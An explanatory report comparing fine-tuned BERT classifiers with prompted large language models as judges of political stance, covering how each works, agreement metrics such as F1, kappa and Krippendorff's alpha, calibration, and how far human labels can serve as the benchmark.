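# Fine-tuned BERT classifiers and prompted large language models as judges of political stance

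## Political stance, and two ways to have a machine label it

Stance detection means deciding from a text whether its author is for or against a named person, policy or claim, or neither. Political scientists use it to measure what legislators, newspapers and social media users think of a candidate or a law. Since chatbots came into wide use, researchers have also applied it to chatbots' answers, to see whether they lean to one political side. One person can read and label a few hundred texts, but for hundreds of thousands, researchers use a machine, mostly in one of two ways. One is to take a small pretrained language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and train it further on texts that people have already labelled. The other is to give a large general-purpose model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, written instructions and ask it for a label.

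### Stance, sentiment and slant

Stance is the position a text takes towards a target: for, against or neither. The target can be a person ("Joe Biden"), a policy ("a carbon tax") or a claim ("vaccines are safe"). *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, also includes events, ideas and topics. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists, defines stance as "how an individual would answer a proposition". Under that definition, a text has no stance until the researcher specifies the proposition.

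Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, and it needs no target. For example, "I am happy" has a positive sentiment but no target. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) represents sentiment as a function of the text alone, Sentiment(T), and stance as a function of the text given a target, Stance(T | G).

A text's sentiment often differs from its stance. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, give the sentence "I am happy that the government was voted out of office", which is positive in sentiment but opposing in stance if the target is the government. In "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), the sentiment is negative but the author supports the policy. A text can also express a stance with little or no sentiment.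 Burnham's example is "I'm voting for Joe Biden", which might come from an enthusiast or from a dejected progressive who regards Biden as the least bad option.

Measuring only the sentiment directed at the target solves the problem with the sentence about the government, but not the one with the Biden voter, and it fails when the text never mentions the target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) discusses a text that is negative towards Mitt Romney, where the target is Barack Obama. The text's author probably favours Obama, but a reader can infer this only by knowing that the two men ran against each other. Since someone could dislike both, the label records the most probable position. Burnham gives a harder case, a tweet praising the television network Univision that human labellers marked as being against Donald Trump. The label makes sense to readers who remember that Trump had quarrelled with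 the network.

Political slant is where a text falls on a left-right or party scale. A text's stance on one issue does not determine its slant. A sentence against a trade agreement could come from a left-wing trade unionist or a right-wing nationalist. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) therefore treats detecting biased language, meaning a text's inclination towards some perspective, as a separate task from stance detection. Burnham likewise excludes any attempt to guess an author's party from a text that does not discuss parties.

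Researchers sometimes use party as a stand-in for stance because party is easy to look up. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) collected tweets about Biden and Trump by members of the US Congress and scored each tweet 1 if the member belonged to the candidate's party and −1 if not. Any tweet by Nancy Pelosi containing the word "Biden" therefore counted as favourable to Biden, even if it only announced the time of his speech. Labels like these, which come from something other than reading the text, are called proxy labels.

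### How an encoder classifier works

An encoder classifier is a small pretrained model, such as BERT or its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, that researchers have fine-tuned to output one of a fixed set of labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *BERT*. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The smaller version of BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and its twelve layers then revise each vector using all the others, both before and after it. About 110 million numbers, called weights, control these revisions.

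Pretraining sets the weights. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the model to predict them from the surrounding words. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with another token chosen at random, and left 10% unchanged. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), "lunch was delicious" may lose its last word, become "lunch was gasp", or stay the same. Not every picked token is blanked because the texts people later want to classify contain no blank markers, and a model trained only on blanks might predict well only where it finds one. No human has to label anything at this stage, since the original text supplies the right answers. Predicting a missing word well takes a good deal of information about grammar,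 topic and meaning, and after pretraining the vectors carry that information.

To get from vectors to stance labels, researchers add a classification head. BERT places a special marker before the first word of every input, and the final vector at that marker, call it h, stands for the whole text. The head is a table of weights, W, with one column for each label. For three labels it holds 768 × 3 = 2,304 numbers, next to nothing compared with the model underneath. Multiplying h by W gives one score z for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

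p(label) = exp(z_label) / [exp(z_for) + exp(z_against) + exp(z_neither)]

For the earlier sentence about the government, the classifier might give scores of 0.5 for "for", 2.5 for "against" and 0 for "neither" (invented but plausible numbers). The probabilities are then 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07, so the classifier outputs "against".

A new head starts with random weights, so its first outputs are useless. Fine-tuning improves them using labelled examples. For each example, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier gave the sentence a probability of 0.82 for "against" and 0.11 for "for", the loss is −ln(0.82), or 0.20, when the human label is "against" and −ln(0.11), or 2.2, when it is "for". Confident errors therefore produce a large loss. The program then calculates whether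 to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, changes it slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and three epochs, or full passes through the training examples. They adjusted every weight in both the head and the encoder. Jurafsky and Martin note that small changes to the last few layers are often enough.

This procedure does not specify the target for the classifier. If every training label records a stance towards the government, the classifier will output a stance towards the government for any text, even a football report. A new target requires new labelled examples and usually a new classifier, which is the method's main drawback.

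The other drawback is that researchers must watch for overfitting, in which the classifier fits its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new texts. Tsvetkov (2022) explains in her lecture slides that if a word happens to occur only in training texts with one label, the classifier gives it a very high weight and then does badly on texts without it.

For this reason researchers do not judge a classifier by the texts they trained it on. They divide the labelled texts into a training set, used to set the weights, a validation set, used to make choices such as the size of each step or when to stop, and a test set, kept back until everything else is settled. Burnham gives 70-15-15 and 60-20-20 per cent as common divisions, so 1,000 labelled tweets would leave 150 or 200 for the test. The validation set cannot also serve as the test set, because if someone trains ten versions and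 keeps the one with the best validation score, the choice is partly luck and the score will tend to overstate how well that version does on new texts. When labels are scarce, researchers can use cross-validation instead. For example, they split the texts into ten parts, train ten classifiers on nine parts each, test each one on the part left out, and average the results.

### How a prompted judge works

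A prompted judge is a large language model that labels texts from written instructions, without training on the task. Like BERT, it first learns by predicting words, but it predicts the next word rather than a missing one. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. It is far larger than BERT, with billions of weights or more, and it gives its label by generating text.

The researcher begins with a codebook, the written rules that tell a human or a model which label to give. For the running example, it might tell the labeller to decide whether the author is for the government, against it, or neither; to judge the position and not the tone; to treat approval of the government's defeat as "against"; and to answer "neither" if the text does not bear on the government. The prompt contains these rules, then the text to be labelled, marked off from the rules, and then the list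 of permitted labels with a request for exactly one. Burnham puts the task and the permitted answers in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and uses the user message to name the target, repeat the permitted answers and present the text. Some researchers add a few correctly labelled texts (few-shot prompting), and others ask the model to write out its reasoning before the label (chain-of-thought prompting).

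A prompted model needs the target stated in the prompt, where it is easy to leave out. Bucher and Martini print the prompt they used for tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. It asks for the "attitudinal stance towards the given text" and offers two labels, "negative attitudinal stance towards" and "positive attitudinal stance towards", but does not name Kavanaugh. A tweet that attacks the senators who opposed him is negative towards them and positive towards him, and the prompt does not specify which stance to report. Any accuracy figure for a prompted model depends on details like this.

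Given the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out that predicting the next word is classification, with each word as a class. The arithmetic is the same as in BERT's classification head, except that the head chooses among three labels and the prompted model chooses among its entire vocabulary. Only the instructions restrict the prompted model to "for", "against" and "neither".

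Researchers can constrain the model's output in several ways. The temperature setting divides all the scores by a constant before softmax, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the most probable token. Burnham recommends zero. Griswold and colleagues used it and still saw scores shift slightly between runs on some tasks, typically by no more than 0.1. Researchers can also add a fixed bonus to the scores of the label words, so that the model almost never picks any other word.

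The last step is parsing, in which a short program turns the model's reply into a label. A reply of "Against" can be used as it is. But the model may write that the author is for a change of government and therefore against the present one, and a program that looks for the word "for" first will record that reply as support for the government. Griswold and colleagues extracted their scores with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Bucher and Martini compared each reply with the list of permitted labels and sent the prompt again until the reply matched one of them.

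### Entailment classifiers and fine-tuned large models

Some judges, such as entailment classifiers, fall between these two designs. An entailment classifier is a small encoder that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if a human who read the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from a well-known training collection, "I'm confused" entails "Not all of it is very clear to me".

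This turns into stance detection when the hypothesis states a stance. Burnham pairs each document with "The author of this text supports Trump". For the running example, a researcher would pair the sentence with "The author of this text supports the government" and "The author of this text opposes the government", and expect entailment only for the second. One hypothesis is not enough for three labels, because a text that does not support the government may oppose it or have nothing to do with it. With several hypotheses, researchers usually choose the most probable one. If support gets a probability of 0.4, opposition 0.3 and neutrality 0.2, this rule returns "for", but a researcher who tested support alone, with the usual threshold of 0.5, would record no support.

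Entailment classifiers are attractive because judging stance toward a new target requires only a new hypothesis sentence. In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) trained entailment classifiers for politics on 201,691 documents and 852 hypotheses. Their validation set had about 10,000 documents with hypotheses that were new to the classifier and about 5,000 with hypotheses from training, so they could check for overfitting to the hypotheses by comparing performance on the two groups.

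Entailment classifiers are less flexible, though, because a hypothesis has to be short and simple, and a codebook with several conditions and exceptions does not fit into one. They also rely closely on a text's wording. Burnham's example is "come and take it", a phrase that American conservatives use to support gun ownership, which is not clear from the words alone. The phrase may well have appeared in a large model's pretraining data, and a researcher can explain it in the prompt. With an ordinary encoder classifier, the researcher can add texts that use the phrase to the training set.

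Researchers can also fine-tune a large language model. They present the instructions and the text as in prompting, treat the correct label as the next word, and adjust the model's weights to make that word more probable, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains BERT's head. The tuned model still answers in words, but its labels now depend on the training examples as well as the codebook. Griswold and colleagues list few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting among their fine-tuning strategies, but most authors reserve "fine-tuning" for training that changes the model's weights, which neither method does.

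### Why an audit needs a judge

An audit is a systematic measurement of political slant in a chatbot's answers or another body of text. To audit a chatbot, a researcher writes a set of political questions, asks the chatbot each one many times in varying words, and collects the answers. With 50 questions, 20 versions of each and 10 chatbots, there are 10,000 answers in prose. Before the researcher can calculate a slant score, a person or a machine has to read each answer and decide whether it is for or against the policy in question, such as a wealth tax, a border wall or an abortion ban.

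The researcher then assigns a direction to each target, for instance by counting support for a wealth tax as left and support for a border wall as right, and adds up the labels. These assignments reflect the researcher's own view of what belongs to which side, not the judge's. A judge can also score slant directly by placing an answer on a left-right scale without naming a target, but then the meaning of "left" depends on the judge or the codebook.

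Large collections of text take too long to label by hand. Burnham estimates that one researcher can label 300 tweets in a few hours. His replication of a study of attitudes to COVID-19 covered 862,923 tweets, which at three hours per 300 would have taken one researcher about 8,600 hours, or more than four working years. Auditors therefore use a machine for most of the labelling and have people label a few hundred texts to check the machine's labels.

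## How agreement with human labels is scored

Several scores measure how well a machine's labels match human labels on the same texts, and they can differ widely. The classifier in the example below gets 0.92 on one score and 0.71 on another for the same 200 labels. All the scores use the human labels as the standard, although careful people also disagree about ambiguous texts.

### The confusion matrix and accuracy

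In an invented example, people label 200 tweets by their stance towards the government and find 14 for, 20 against and 166 neither. An encoder classifier then labels the same tweets. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many tweets received each combination of human and machine label.

| Human label | Classifier: for | Classifier: against | Classifier: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
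| For | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Against | 1 | 14 | 5 | 20 |
| Neither | 1 | 3 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 172 | 200 |

Published matrices differ in layout. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) puts the human labels in the rows, as this report does, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts them in the columns.

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two labels match:

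accuracy = (8 + 14 + 162) / 200 = 0.92

The classifier's accuracy of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always output "neither" would have an accuracy of 166/200, or 0.83, without finding any opinions. The classifier makes 16 errors, and that program would make 34.

Unbalanced labels are common in political text. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) tested nine large language models on 34 classification tasks from political science, one of which was to spot populist rhetoric in Italian party manifestos. The best model on this task had an accuracy of 0.904, but its F1 score, which measures how well it found the populist sentences, was only 0.455.

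### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each label. Precision is the share of the machine's uses of a label that match the human label. Recall is the share of texts people gave that label that the machine labelled the same way. The classifier labelled 10 tweets "for", and 8 of them matched the human label, so its precision is 0.80. People labelled 14 tweets "for", so its recall is 8/14, or 0.57.

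The F1 score combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 7% of tweets are "for", a program that labelled every tweet "for" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.07. The ordinary average of these is 0.54, but the F1 is 0.13.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
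| Against | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three labels' F1 scores, here 0.79. Because each label counts equally, the 14 tweets in favour of the government have the same total weight as the 166 labelled "neither". The program that always outputs "neither" has an F1 of 0.91 on that label and 0 on the other two, so its macro-F1 is about 0.30.

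Some researchers calculate macro-F1 differently, by averaging precision and recall over the labels first and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the tweets this also gives 0.79. However, *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the two versions can differ by up to 0.5 and rank classifiers differently. Opitz looked at 42 overview papers from recent classification contests and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8% of them. One team in such a contest trained its system for one version and later learned that the organisers had used the other.

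F1 also doesn't show whether a model uses a label too often or too rarely. Tai and Li had a language model sort politicians' statements about EU summits into those that claim credit, share credit, shift blame or merely describe. Precision for "descriptive" was 0.59 and recall was 0.82. The model used the label 70 times, and in 29 of those cases the human label was one of the other three. A judge of political stance that made the same mistake would label too many texts neutral.

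Another weakness of precision is that it changes with how common a label is. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the texts that oppose a policy and wrongly marks 5% of the rest as opposed. If half the texts in a test set oppose the policy, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 0.95. If only 5% of a corpus does, its precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 0.49, so about half of the "opposed" labels are wrong. Researchers often balance test sets to get enough examples of rare labels, but the precision and F1 from such a set don't apply to the full corpus. Recall is 0.90 in both cases, provided the texts within each label are of the same kind. Opitz therefore suggests reporting recall for every label when there are only a few labels.

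### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who both use one label most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa subtracts that accidental agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each label, the share of texts to which the first coder gives that label is multiplied by the share to which the second coder gives it, and chance agreement is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the label frequencies alone would produce.

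For example, two people sort 200 texts into "neutral" and "takes a side". They agree on 85% of the texts, and each marks 90% as neutral. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is low because they rarely agree on which texts take a side. They mark the same 165 texts as neutral and the same 5 as taking a side, and disagree on the other 30. They therefore agree on only 5 of the 35 texts that at least one of them marks as taking a side.

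For the classifier on the tweets, chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.83 × 0.86 = 0.726, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726), or 0.71. The program that always outputs "neither" has a kappa of 0.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, has the same numerator as kappa and a different denominator:

MCC = (accuracy − chance agreement) / √[(1 − M)(1 − H)]

M is the sum of the squared shares of the machine's labels, and H is the same sum for the human labels. Here M is 0.750 and H is 0.704, which makes the MCC 0.71 as well. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC for two-label tasks because it is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the matrix. The F1 of a two-label task depends on which label the researcher treats as positive. On a task about stance towards the Women's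 March, Hilbig's best model had an MCC of 0.623 and an accuracy of 0.852, but its F1 was 0.905 because the positive label was the more common one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how often two labels on the same text differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if drawn at random from all the labels pooled together. The two coders above produced 400 labels, 360 of them neutral, so expected disagreement is 2 × 360 × 40 / (400 × 399), or 0.180. Observed disagreement is 0.15, and alpha is 0.17, the same as kappa after rounding. Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are more than two coders or when some coders skipped texts.

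On an ordered scale, researchers can also count a small disagreement as less serious than a reversal. For *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 11 chatbots in 16 languages, two people placed 95 English passages on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They chose the same point for 62.1% of the passages and were within one point for 89.5%. Unweighted kappa, which counts every mismatch equally, was 0.44. Weighted kappa, which here counted each mismatch by the square of its distance, was 0.60. Both values are correct, but a reader cannot compare a weighted kappa from one study with an unweighted one from another.

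Some researchers distrust chance correction because it can give a low score to coders who nearly always agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves. On whether a text was about fiscal policy, their average pairwise agreement was 88.0% and alpha was 0.73. On whether a text raised commercial issues, agreement was slightly higher, at 90.0%, but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts raised them. They also warn that with 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single label can move alpha a lot. Kappa behaves the same way. If two coders each mark three texts out of 100 as political and have two of them in common, kappa is 0.66. If one coder then unmarks one of the shared texts, kappa falls to 0.39.

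One response is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is twice the observed agreement minus 1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports it for three experts who agreed on 92.6% of their judgements but had a kappa of 0.067. For the two coders who agreed on only five political texts out of 35, the adjusted kappa is 0.70, while the ordinary kappa is 0.17. The ordinary kappa is more useful for auditing political content, because the audit is about the rare texts that take a side.

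### Graded scales and the shifted judge

When people and the judge give each text a number, such as −1 for complete opposition and 1 for complete support, the usual score is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the human score for a text, y is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Griswold and colleagues used the Pearson correlation as their main measure because it does not depend on which side counts as positive and is less sensitive than F1 to unbalanced labels. On two-label data it equals the MCC.

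The formula for r subtracts each scorer's average, so r does not change if the judge adds a constant to every score. Suppose people give four chatbot answers about a wealth tax the scores −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the judge gives −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The correlation is 1, but the average human score is −0.2, mild opposition, and the judge's average is 0.1, mild support. An auditor who trusted the judge because of the correlation would report the wrong side. Multiplying every score by a positive constant also leaves r unchanged, so a judge that halves every difference between chatbots can still have a correlation of 1.

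The remedy is to report the mean signed error, the average of the judge's score minus the human score (+0.3 in this example). *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports it for two small language models used as judges. On average, one scored texts 23.04 points higher than people did and the other 9.54 points higher. The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.53) than with the human scores (0.28 and 0.34), so agreement between judges can't replace comparison with human scores.

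Results also vary by judge in political audits. Amayuelas and colleagues used three judge models from different developers to assess whether chatbots had given equal help to requests for and against the same position. The strictest judge rated 85.9% of pairs as even-handed and the most lenient rated 97.2%, so the strictest found five times as many uneven pairs. The judges still agreed on which topics were treated least evenly and which side got more help.

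The correlation also depends on whether researchers compare single passages or topic averages. Amayuelas and colleagues compared human ratings with a simple statistical classifier that placed each passage between a chatbot's own arguments for and against a topic. The rank correlation for single passages was between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pearson correlation for topic averages was between 0.51 and 0.77, since errors on single passages partly cancel. The higher figures support claims about topics but not about any one text. The correlation also varies with who the human raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

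### The sampling error of a small test set

A test set is a sample, and another 200 tweets would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p measured on n texts, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

An accuracy of 0.92 measured on 200 texts has a margin of error of ±0.04, so the true accuracy could easily be 0.88 or 0.96. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. Hilbig recommends starting with 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases. At this accuracy, the margin is ±0.05 with 100 cases and ±0.03 with 300.

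The uncertainty is much larger for rare labels. The classifier's recall of 0.57 on "for" is based on 14 tweets, and its interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Amayuelas and colleagues had the same problem when they measured how often their classifier ranked a supportive passage above an opposing one. The rate was 0.98 for one English rater and 0.62 for the Greek rater, with 0.5 expected by chance. But each rater had marked only five to nine passages as opposing, and the Greek interval included 0.5, so the researchers drew no conclusion about Greek.

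There is no simple interval formula for macro-F1 or kappa, so researchers use the bootstrap. They draw 200 texts from the test set at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this a thousand times or more. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. To compare two classifiers, they score both on the same redrawn texts each time and calculate the interval for the difference. Tai and Li used this method to test whether a clearer codebook helped a model label news reports of political violence in Pakistan. On 1,045 reports, the F1 for the category "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, a gain of 0.106, with an interval from 0.031 to 0.185. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain even with a test set five times the usual size.

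Both methods assume that the texts are independent. In a chatbot audit, 20 wordings of one question tend to produce similar answers, so 200 test answers to ten questions contain less information than 200 answers to different questions. Resampling whole questions in the bootstrap, with all their answers, gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

### Confidence scores, calibration and thresholds

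An encoder classifier's confidence score is the highest of its label probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if these scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To check this, researchers group the test texts by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

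Suppose the classifier has a confidence of at least 0.9 on 160 of the 200 tweets. Its average confidence on these is 0.97, and it labels 156 of them correctly, an accuracy of 0.975. On the other 40, its average confidence is 0.78, but it labels only 28 correctly, an accuracy of 0.70. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.02, and most of it comes from overconfidence on those 40 tweets. Dividing the classifier's scores by a temperature chosen on the validation set often reduces this error without changing any label. Good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful, though. If 83% of the tweets are "neither", a program that gives every tweet that label with a confidence of 0.83 is perfectly calibrated, but it never identifies a tweet that takes a stance.

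Prompted judges are harder to check in this way. Some providers report the probability of the label's first token, but if the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability mostly reflects a conclusion already in the text and tends to be close to 1. Researchers can instead ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, or repeat the prompt and count how often the same label comes back. Both measures need the same comparison with human labels.

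A confidence threshold is a cut-off below which researchers discard the machine's labels. With a cut-off of 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.92 on all 200 tweets to 0.975 on the 160 that remain. But the threshold disproportionately removes tweets that take a side, because these are harder to label. People labelled 34 of the 200 tweets (17%) as for or against the government. If only 12 of those 34 remain, the share falls to 7.5%, and an analysis of the remaining tweets would miss more than half of the political opinion in the data. Researchers who use a threshold should therefore report how many texts they kept and the score on the full test set, and should have people label the discarded texts.

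### Unusable outputs

Prompted judges sometimes return no valid label, either because they refuse or because their reply does not fit the permitted format. Hilbig scored only the usable outputs. This made little difference when the models were given one text at a time, since only 95 of 147,825 outputs were unusable. When he put ten texts in each prompt to save time, one model's outputs were unusable for 72% of the items on one task. A score on the remaining 28% is weak evidence of how that model would do on the whole corpus.

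Counting an unusable output as an error is safer than dropping it. If a judge labels 190 of 200 texts and gets 180 right, its accuracy is 0.90, whereas dropping the ten failures would give 0.947. In the confusion matrix, the failures go in an extra "no label" column. They lower recall for the label that people gave but don't affect precision. Recording them as "neither" would be worse than dropping them, because it adds neutral labels that the judge never gave. Bucher and Martini repeated the prompt until they got a valid label. This leaves no failures to count, so studies that do it should report the number of retries.

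A refusal by the chatbot under audit is different because it is part of the behaviour that the audit measures. Amayuelas and colleagues checked by hand which chatbot responses were refusals and found 790 among about 74,000. They then repeated their main analysis twice, changing what they left out for each topic and language with a refusal. The first time they dropped only the chatbot that refused, and the second time they dropped all 11 chatbots. The main result held both times.

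## How far human labels can serve as the standard

Accuracy, F1 and kappa against human labels measure how well a machine judges stance only if the human labels deserve to be the standard. The usual argument for counting a machine's different label as an error assumes that each text has a correct label and that trained people who read the text carefully find it. Neither assumption holds for every political text.

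### Whether each text has one correct label

A stance label can describe the author's actual position or the position a reader can infer from the text. *ConStance* (2017), a study of tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, separates the two because an annotator may rightly see no stance in a tweet and still be wrong about the person who wrote it. On such a tweet, two annotators using different definitions will disagree although neither has misread it. A codebook can settle this by choosing one definition. For a chatbot audit, the position a reader can infer is the natural choice because the audit concerns what the answers convey to users.

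Some texts omit information that annotators need to judge their stance, such as who wrote them, and careful reading cannot supply it. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) gives the example "The global warming debate is over", which different annotators labelled "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The sentence probably means that the evidence is conclusive if a climate scientist wrote it, but it could mean that the scare has passed if the writer opposes climate policy.

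Annotators can agree closely when a text expresses a clear position. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025), 33 annotators, four-fifths of them with doctorates, placed 25 sentences on a left-right scale, including "Universal healthcare is essential for a just and equitable society". The annotators agreed closely, and most of the language models agreed with one another even more closely. But the researchers had written or adapted the sentences to cover the scale from left to right, so most of them expressed a clear position. Many sentences in real tweets and chatbot answers are as clear as the one about healthcare, but some are not, and the premise that a text has one correct label fits only the clear ones.

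### Where doctoral coders and models disagree

The largest recent test of the premise about trained readers comes from Nakamura and colleagues, whose alpha values for fiscal policy and commercial issues appeared in the previous section. They took 13 studies published in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025, and added a fourteenth as a hard case, on whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat. For each study they chose one yes-or-no concept, drew 100 texts at random and wrote a codebook from the description in the article. The three researchers, all doctoral students with training in political science, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), received the same codebooks. The codebooks also went to 165 American crowd workers,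 who each applied one to 20 texts.

Agreement among the three coders (alpha) ranged from 0.87 on whether a campaign message attacks the opponent to −0.02 on whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric, and it was below 0.4 in half of the studies. The disputed texts were ambiguous. In one, an MP praises a colleague's "distinguished record" and promises to meet her about maternity care, and the coders had to decide whether a courtesy counts as emotive. In another, a delegate calls climate change a threat to "the very survival of our people" in the Maldives without mentioning conflict or security.

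Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the coders. They also held out each coder in turn, divided the texts by whether the other two agreed, and checked how often a model matched the held-out coder.

| Measure | Seven studies with higher human alpha | Seven studies with lower human alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Average alpha between a model and a coder, all models except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
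| Model matches the held-out coder, other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches the held-out coder, other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among the models, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among the models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the texts where the coders disagreed, the models' average impurity was about 0.26, which is the value when two of the 13 models disagree with the rest.

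Models therefore agreed with a coder about as often as another coder did, and they had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and codebooks, and that a model is not automatically wrong when it differs from a human label. This is a reasonable reading of the table, but it does not establish that the models are right, since agreement would also reach human levels if models and coders made the same mistakes.

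One study tested whether a clearer codebook improves agreement, using the advice that American officials gave during Cold War crises. The label was whether a text dealt with the adversary's domestic politics, and alpha among the coders was only 0.27. The coders rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases, and then they and the models labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the coders rose to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. The small models Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions. Some of the coders' gain may come from familiarity, since they had written the new rules and seen the texts before. The models had neither advantage, and most of the recent ones also improved. Different crowd workers used the old and new codebooks,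 and those with the new one disagreed less among themselves (a Gini impurity of 0.29 against 0.42). The crowd workers' agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance.

When human and model labels disagree, the easiest step for an auditor is to repair the codebook before attributing errors to the annotators or the model. Disagreement among several models is a good guide to which texts need human review. If a text remains ambiguous under a clear codebook, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for the final estimate instead of forcing a label.

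### Whether the human benchmark was too low

The human coders may have set a low standard for the models. The coders, who also wrote the paper, had no training for the 14 tasks, did no pilot coding and never met to resolve differences, though content analysts normally take these steps to raise reliability. The codebooks were reconstructed from published articles with the help of GPT-5.5 and may have lost distinctions that the original coders relied on. If a trained team would reach an alpha of 0.8 on a task where these coders reached 0.4, a model that also reaches 0.4 is not as good as a human in the sense most researchers care about.

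Nakamura and colleagues concede that their benchmark probably understates what a trained team would achieve. They skipped meetings among the coders because discussion would have given the coders information that was not in the codebook and so not available to the models. They also report three checks.

Three of the 14 studies had original human labels for the same concept. The authors disagreed with those labels about as often as with one another. In the Cold War study under the old codebook, they disagreed with the labels less often than with one another.

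Two political scientists who work on climate security and three who work on the World Bank's fiscal conditions then labeled 20 texts each on their topic. Half were easy texts, on which the models agreed most, and half were hard texts, on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another on 93% of the easy texts and 60% of the hard ones, the same rates as the three authors. Coin flips would produce 50% agreement on a yes-or-no label, so expertise did very little to help the specialists agree on the hard texts.

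The remaining check used three more datasets with detailed codebooks written by other researchers. In two of them, several original coders had labelled each text. Their alpha among themselves was 0.45 and 0.56, and the authors' was 0.51 and 0.55. GPT-5.5's alpha with the original coders was 0.44 and 0.54. The third dataset sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Alpha with its original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5, 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 0.46 for the authors.

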